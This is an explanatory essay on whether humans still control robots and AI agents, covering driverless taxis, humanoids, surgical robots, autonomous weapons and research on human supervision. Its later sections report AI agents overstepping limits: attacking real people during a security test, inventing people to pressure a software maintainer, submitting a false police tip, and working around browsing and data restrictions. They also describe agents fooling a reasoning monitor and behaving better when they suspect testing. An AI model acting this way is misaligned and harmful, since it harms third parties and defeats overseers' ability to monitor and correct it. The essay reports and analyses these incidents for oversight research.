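Human advice can also make a car less safe. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. One case does not show how often this happens, but it shows that remote agents and the software can miss each other's mistakes.

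### The crash record

Waymo says its cars have been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the distance was 271 million miles and that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

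An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on about 50 million miles of driverless travel. Hughes (2026) objected in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

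Any such comparison has to use human drivers on similar roads. Waymo chooses where it operates, which could make its record look better than it would elsewhere. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes their record look better too. Since the company and an outside group both found large reductions, Waymo's cars are probably safer than human drivers in the places where they run. The mileage is still too small to compare deaths, because the expected number for American drivers over 271 million miles is only three or four.

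The crash record of self-driving cars measures the cars and their remote staff together, so a good record doesn't show how much humans control the cars. The record could look the same whether the staff helped once an hour or once a week. A good record does weaken one argument for human control, that a person at the wheel makes a car safer.

### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another incident, on Highway 280, had involved police vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a viral video of a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were holding back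 traffic.

The order applied only to California, although the headline in Technopolis News suggested otherwise. Waymo then kept its cars running on city streets but suspended freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The suspension is strong evidence that people can still correct a whole fleet of these robots. The cars had no way to resist, and the company complied. California has also given local emergency officials a faster way to intervene. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let them declare a temporary restricted zone, which driverless cars must leave and may not enter.

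Correcting the fault was much harder than stopping the cars. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones again even though the DMV had imposed an earlier restriction and the company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in some of the earlier cases, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards.

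These incidents also expose a weakness in relying on robots to request help. Software that does not detect a closure will not request help with it. A car that drives into a row of cones without calling for help may look very independent in the statistics because it has gone a long time without human attention. Fan-out is informative only if neglect time ends when the robot starts to go wrong, not when its software detects the problem.

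Sheridan's view that the last 10% of replacing a person is the hardest has held up well for driverless cars. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the fleet spreads to more cities, the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. Each car may need less human help while the total rises. If each car needs half as much help but the fleet triples, the company needs 50% more remote staff.

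### Humanoids

Sheridan wrote in 2016 that nobody had shown general-purpose humanoids to be effective. The best recent results come from factories, where the work is repetitive and engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

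This is a company's account of its own proof of concept. People chose the job and set up the line, but the success rate does not show who was watching or how often anyone stepped in. Suppose the robot handles one part every 30 seconds and a person needs a minute to fix each failure. At 96% success, the robot would fail about once every 12.5 minutes, so one person could look after about 13 robots (a fan-out of 13.5). At 99.6%, it would fail about once every two hours, and one person could look after 126. The last few percentage points therefore affect staffing far more than output.

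In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

A robot that fails two times in five needs a person close by, and this one was simulated, so its failures could not break anything or hurt anyone. But the result is impressive because OpenAI did not build the model specifically to control robots. Chalmers suggested that an explosion in one ability might leave others behind, and physical skill seemed likely to lag. If general-purpose models can already control a body fairly well, improvements in AI software may reach robots sooner than that suggests. The simulation cannot show how well the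 model would handle slippery plates and loose cables in the real world.

Home robots have depended much more on people. When the company 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it planned for employees in virtual-reality headsets to steer the robot through chores it could not do alone. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, who tried one, reported that she had not seen it do any tasks autonomously.

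While an employee is steering, the fan-out is at most one, and the robot is a teleoperator in Sheridan's sense. The robot is under human control, but only partly under its owner's, because the owner chooses the chore and the time while a stranger watches through the robot's cameras and moves its hands. The need for operators may shrink, since recordings of people steering the robot can help train it to do the same chores by itself.

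On this evidence, Sheridan's doubts about general-purpose humanoids were largely justified in late 2026. Developers had shown a robot doing one factory job well and a language model doing ten simulated tasks unreliably, but they had not shown a robot doing a range of jobs well.

### Surgical robots

Surgery is the clearest case of continuous human control. The da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, copies a surgeon's hand movements at a console with arms inside the patient. The surgeon sets the goal, watches the whole time and can stop at any moment. The software makes only small adjustments, such as filtering out tremor.

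Researchers rate surgical robots on a scale from level 1, where the robot only assists, to level 5, full autonomy. *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership* (Merdin-Uygur, Ozturkcan and colleagues, 2025) places the da Vinci at level 1. In a 2024 review, Audrey Lee and colleagues applied the scale to the 49 surgical robots that American regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3, where the robot can offer a plan and carry it out once the surgeon approves. None was at level 4 or 5.

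The fan-out formula gives the da Vinci surgical robot a value of about one, since its neglect time is close to zero. That is too high, because an operation also needs nurses and assistants to prepare the robot's arms and work beside the patient. The formula's value can't fall below one, so it doesn't account for a machine that needs several people.

Merdin-Uygur and colleagues interviewed eleven staff at a Turkish public hospital, ten of whom had worked with surgical robots. Some described the robot as a tool like a pair of scissors, and surgeons saw it as an extension of their own bodies. Almost all of them thought fully autonomous robot surgeons were highly improbable in the foreseeable future, which is close to Sheridan's forecast. They know from experience how surgeons use current robots, but that does not necessarily make them good at predicting what engineers will build.

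In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its research robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon steering it. The organs had been removed from the animals, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing. The experiment suggests that robots will eventually be dexterous enough to perform surgery without a surgeon at the controls. Regulators, hospitals and patients may insist on one for longer, because somebody has to answer for an irreversible mistake.

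Close control does not guarantee safety. Merdin-Uygur and colleagues cite recent evidence of more bile duct injuries in robot-assisted procedures, and suggest that surgeons may trust the combination of person and machine too much. Surgeons have far more control over a da Vinci than anyone has over a moving Waymo car, but that does not show whether either machine causes less harm than the method it replaces.

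### Weapons that select targets

Once activated by a person, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons existed long before Sheridan's review. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. The Phalanx gun on American warships can automatically detect, track and fire at incoming missiles.

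People set the goal for both the Phalanx and the Harpy by choosing the area or the kind of target, but they have different amounts of control afterwards. A warship's crew can watch the Phalanx and switch it off, while the Harpy can attack without anyone confirming its target. If a commander sends the Harpy to the wrong place, or a hospital's equipment happens to resemble a military radar, having chosen the goal beforehand does not prevent a mistaken attack.

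Radio jamming gives armies a reason to build more weapons that depend less on a human operator. In the war in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have added software that follows a target during the last part of the flight. A pilot who picks a tank and lets the drone finish the approach has still chosen the target. If the software chooses the tank, the pilot has handed over a much more important decision than how to steer the final approach, even though the two drones may look the same from the ground.

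Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or the weapon itself chose the target. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones used in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. The panel did not establish that any of them had chosen and killed a person without human involvement. Armies have little reason to publish records that would settle such cases, so the evidence on weapons is much weaker than the evidence on driverless taxis.

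Rules on human control leave room for interpretation. The US military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Langman, Capicotto and colleagues (2021), in *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, describe a stricter proposal for people to keep meaningful control even after deployment. They also cite a European Parliament resolution calling for a "human-in-command approach" to automated weapons. Neither quoted phrase specifies how long a person must have to consider a target, or whether people must be able to recall the weapon.

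Fan-out is undefined for a weapon that nobody can contact, because the interaction effort is zero and the formula divides by it. One person could launch a thousand such weapons, but it would be misleading to say that the person was operating them.

### What became of the 2016 forecast

The forecast was most accurate about direction, which means setting a machine's goals. Passengers choose where taxis go, manufacturers choose which parts a humanoid packs, and commanders choose where to send weapons. Sheridan was also right that people would keep steering surgical robots and would stay involved in driving because of unusual situations.

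The forecast is wrong if "control" means frequent intervention. A Waymo car gets at most a few minutes of remote help per hour of driving, and probably much less. Factory robots are an even better counterexample because they are more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million in use in 2024, more than a thousand for every car in Waymo's fleet. Many run the same program for months, and robots at Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, have long built other robots unattended for up to 30 days at a time.

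Fanuc was already doing this well before 2016, so on the strict reading Sheridan's claim was false when he wrote it. He knew the field too well to have meant that, so he must have had a looser kind of control in mind. The table shows how the verdict on his claim changes with the minimum level of control required.

| Minimum for "controlled" | Robots that meet it | Robots that do not |
|---|---|---|
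| A person steers the movements | Da Vinci surgical robots, home robots under remote operation | Driverless taxis, most factory robots |
| A person watches whenever the robot is working | Da Vinci surgical robots, home robots under remote operation | Driverless taxis, unattended factory robots |
| A person can stop it while it is working | Surgical robots, driverless taxis, most factory robots | Weapons that nobody can contact after launch |
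| People check or reprogram it from time to time | Almost all robots | Single-use weapons after launch |

Sheridan's claim about "essentially all" robots is true only in the bottom two rows. The last row is easy to satisfy, because even a factory robot that an engineer inspects once a decade would count as "intermittently monitored and reprogrammed."

The philosopher Sven Nyholm defends a version of this broad view in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). He argues that automated cars and military robots act in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage them, and he quotes the US Defense Science Board's statement that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree". When he wrote, the automated cars on public roads nearly always had someone in the driver's seat. His account still fits an empty Waymo car if the company that updates the software counts as its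 supervisor, but that is much less supervision than a person in the driver's seat could provide.

Nyholm's argument works better for responsibility, which is his main concern. He points out that people who knowingly use a dangerous device that behaves at random can be responsible for the harm it does, even though they cannot control it. Similarly, Waymo can be responsible for a car entering a construction zone when nobody at the company was watching. Identifying who is responsible does not show that they could have prevented the accident.

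A more informative forecast would set a minimum amount of human help, for example that the average driverless taxi in 2036 will still need at least one minute of it per hour of driving. Waymo's cars may already need less than that, but the company has not released the figures needed to check.

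## Does human supervision amount to control?

Decades of research on plant operators, pilots and drivers suggests that people are worst at noticing, understanding and stopping a machine's faults when the machine usually works well. In 2026, a government testing institute and a leading AI company took days or months to notice that AI agents they were running had acted against real people and organisations without approval.

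### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they cannot automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

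Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer may be rusty when it fails. The failure will probably happen in unusual conditions that require more skill than normal. Operators also need to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do this. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the controller opens a valve a little further each hour, and the readings stay normal until the valve is fully open.

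Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor cannot follow a computer's decisions when it makes them too fast or uses too much information, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits her account closely. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots noticed immediately, more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea. But one of them held the nose too high, and the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, yet French investigators found that the crew never identified the stall. All 228 people on board died. The pilots had full manual control and, at least early on, enough time to recover, but they did not understand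 what was happening.

Supervisors do sometimes regain control. In 2008, faulty data led the computers on Qantas Flight 72 to pitch the airliner down twice, but the crew recovered and landed it safely. The problem Bainbridge identified is a tendency that good training can offset, though the training costs money.

### Watching for something rare

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular steps and report when it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge relied on this work when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on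 it.

Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, but 24 signals an hour is far more than most supervisors see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested rarer signals in 2005 by asking people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

More reliable machines therefore tend to have less observant supervisors. The total number of missed faults still falls. In 10,000 images, the first group would have missed 350 of 5,000 tools, and the second would have missed 30 of 100. But anyone who assumes that the supervisor is as observant as before will underestimate how many faults remain.

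### How long drivers need

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they need help. In *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues put 32 drivers in a simulator and warned them either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds' warning decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Individual times vary widely. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in the absence of an emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the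 shorter time and 800 in the longer.

Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers who took back the wheel from an automated car needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In one respect, these experiments overstate how well drivers supervise, because the car alerts them when they need to take over. As de Winter and Eisma complained, drivers of real cars often get no warning.

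In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a self-driving car on a test track. The car drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, then headed for a stationary object, either a dummy car or a large bag. Twenty-one of the people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. Neither reminders to pay attention nor an explanation of the system's limits prevented these crashes.

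A supervisor who catches 72% of dangerous errors is a reasonable second line of defence, but hardly justifies releasing an unreliable machine. If a car made one such error every 1,000 hours, it would crash about once every 3,600 hours under supervision. Engineers could get the same result without a supervisor by making the car 3.6 times as reliable, which is a modest improvement for software.

Sheridan agreed with much of this. In the same 2016 review where he forecast continued human control, he called it fallacious to assume that the driver of an automated car will stay alert. This makes his forecast less comforting, because he predicted that robots will have supervisors but doubted that drivers, one very large group of supervisors, could do the job.

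His doubts do not refute the forecast, because he predicted that people would supervise robots, not that they would do it well. Whether supervision amounts to control also depends a great deal on the robot. Drivers are an especially hard case because most have no training in supervising automation and may have only a second or two to react. The engineers who plan a Mars rover's drives are specialists who can spend hours checking a route.

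### Meaningful human control

Campaigners who wanted limits on autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, before anyone had defined it precisely. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
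- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot. A robot lawnmower that stops for a hedgehog, because its makers and owner would want it to, passes the tracking test even if the owner is asleep. A mower that keeps going when its owner shouts at it to stop fails the test, even though the owner is standing beside it. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, describe this kind of control as indirect, which people can have over a machine without a steering wheel or similar controls.

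A fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 is a good case for both tests. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing the road, killing the man in the driver's seat. Nyholm reports that the car's sensors had not detected the truck, and that Tesla described the customer as "always in control and responsible".

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The federal road-safety regulator estimated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. Going by the takeover studies, an attentive driver would have had enough time to respond, but the car gave no warning because its software had not detected a hazard.

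The car clearly failed the tracking test because it did not respond to the strongest reason anyone involved had, which was to avoid a collision. It also did not respond to Tesla's own reasons. The manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways without crossing traffic, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere.

Tracing is harder to judge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want one person to both understand the system and be responsible. Tesla's engineers understood the sensors, but the company placed formal responsibility on the driver, who seems to have trusted the system more than its design justified. The car therefore fails this test too, unless the engineers count as responsible despite Tesla's statement.

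Nyholm contrasts this with a minor crash three months earlier, when one of Google's experimental cars hit a bus and Google accepted some of the responsibility. Google's car had also failed to respond properly to the traffic around it, but at least the company that understood the software took responsibility. He also cites Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that drivers can't fairly be expected to stay ready for accidents with automated cars because these will be too rare. The experiments on attention support this. A company that relies on drivers to stay ready when most of them cannot makes them take the blame for accidents without giving them any control.

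The two conditions are more useful for identifying false claims of control than for confirming that control exists. They do not specify whose reasons count when an owner wants speed and a pedestrian wants safety, or how reliably the machine must respond.

People can try to control the process that produces a machine as well as the machine itself. Eiben and colleagues consider robots that reproduce and evolve, where people design the evolutionary process but chance shapes each new robot. They suggest making such robots only at a central facility with a "kill switch", fitting them with data recorders, and checking each new generation, since later robots might lack the values that engineers gave the first ones. They think robots with only animal-level intelligence could be dangerous, and warn that the robots might evolve ways around the controls. Such robots are still mostly a laboratory project,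 but companies that build AI agents already have much the same problem, because they design a training process and then have to find out how the resulting model behaves.

### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, describes one such discovery in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a computer-security challenge inside a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. It switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and left internet access on to see how much the models could do.

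In ten runs, agents went outside the test and took action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

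AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of a security alert on 28 July, and within an hour they had stopped every run. But the behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. For up to three days, AISI had people in charge of the agents and a reliable way to stop them, but did not know it needed to stop them.

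Understanding the incident took much longer. In its first report, a week after the discovery, AISI could not say when the agent had realised that its actions were real. It acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Much of that vigilance came from outsiders who had not agreed to supervise the agent.

Critics can fairly object that AISI's test encouraged this behaviour. AISI told agents to break into a network, removed the safeguards, gave them internet access and did not tell them to leave third parties alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But the test conditions do not explain all of it, because some agents went outside the test even when they had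 what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

AISI reran the scenario for its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 was no less likely to attack when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In the Delft philosophers' terms, it could state the relevant reason without tracking it. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

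Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. If the cause was training, the newer models should behave better everywhere, but if it was awareness, they may behave better only when they think somebody is checking.

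### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's first reply, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was mild. The company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. After a fuller investigation, it was harsher about its model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

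On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had got into real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. One case happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

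The company had first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed that case. It then searched 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. Reading the flagged records at one a minute would have taken a person about 77 working years. On this scale, human supervision means that software checks the records and people read what it passes on.

Humans can rely on software to supervise AI only if the software is hard to fool. Claude models write out their reasoning, and Anthropic tested a monitor that reads it afterwards. The monitor would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary.

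People had made the same mistake. In July Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that claim, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

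Other safeguards did better. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block an action before the model can carry it out, reliably catch this sort of behaviour. It also found that the safeguards in a model it sells to the public would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar system that blocks an attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. This division of labour is sensible because the software stops the agent in time, which gives the person time to think.

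### A false tip to the police

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time including some from everyday work inside the company. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting round restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects "minimal" and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents.

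One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the submission to 18 July.

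The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so detectives spent no time on it. But CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police learned of it only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. By then, 81 days had passed since the tip. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said that technology companies must do everything appropriate to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

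This failure of supervision is harder to excuse than AISI's. Nobody had asked the model to attack anything, and it was not especially capable. A person could have understood the problem in seconds, and Anthropic could have stopped the task at any moment. But nobody was looking, so Anthropic had direction and correction but very little supervision.

Most of the behaviour in the report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This problem is milder and more ordinary than the resistance to shutdown that Russell warned about. Sheridan's telerobots stop and call for help when they get stuck, but if an agent tries something else, its supervisor doesn't notice when their help would have been most useful.

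The company replied that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and that it had informed every agency involved. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also stopped giving models live web access during internal evaluations. Cutting off access is more dependable than changing the training, because it works whether or not the training does. But it protects only against agents under test, and customers want agents that can use the web.

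### Low risk, for a worrying reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of the company's own models through three successive arguments: the models probably lack strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the company were wrong about that. The third argument is the weakest, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from a model with hidden misalignment in all its work.

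ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The blogger also notes that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Late detection was evidently a wider problem than a few badly configured tests.

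METR, the evaluator that investigated the pace of Anthropic's research, reviewed the misalignment estimate in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

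The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. The verdict is more credible because a company choosing what to reveal would not normally pick evidence against itself.

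According to METR, people were safe from the July models chiefly because the models could not have done catastrophic damage if they had tried. This is not very reassuring for anyone hoping that human supervision keeps AI safe, because that protection weakens as models become more capable. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, it grew about two and a half times between mid-July and early December. Supervision would have had to improve quickly to keep the risk from rising.

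METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if people recognise it, and Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

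### From software agents to robots

None of these incidents involved a robot, but they matter for Sheridan's claim because developers have begun to use the same kind of general-purpose model to control robots. If a model tends to work around restrictions when it uses a browser, there is no obvious reason it would stop doing so when it controls a robotic arm. A warehouse robot that cannot reach a box because of a safety gate might look for a way past the gate. This is an inference, though. The agents in the worst incidents had instructions to break into computers, and a robot's training and duties might lead to quite different behaviour.

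Misbehavior should be easier to notice in robots than in software agents, at least when people are nearby. A robot climbing over a gate is hard to miss, but an agent can send a false tip without anyone seeing it. Robots are also expensive and cannot copy themselves, while an agent can invent a new identity in seconds.

Acting in time may be harder with a robot. The volunteer who received the harmful code could read it and think before deciding. Someone standing one metre from a robot arm that moves at two metres a second has half a second before it reaches them, far less than drivers need to take over a car. They also can't undo a crushed hand the way they could delete a false tip.

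Engineers solved much of this problem before general-purpose AI existed. Many factory robots have an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors, and light beams that trigger it when someone comes too close. The stop works whatever the software is doing. People have no such switch for an agent whose work is spread across other people's computers. Nor is cutting the power safe for a moving car or a flying drone, which needs software to stop or land safely.

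An emergency stop also doesn't limit what else a robot's software can do. A robot that can send messages could ask a colleague to open the gate, and the request might look routine. The agent incidents are weak evidence of how often robots will misbehave, but good evidence that designers should not rely on written instructions, a well-behaved model or an attentive supervisor as the only safeguard.

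METR attributed the low risk from the July models to their limited ability, and the same explanation applies to robots. The best general-purpose model failed two in five of its attempts at simulated humanoid tasks, so a robot running it would struggle to do anything elaborate, harmful or otherwise. This clumsiness protects people for now, but robot makers are working hard to eliminate it.
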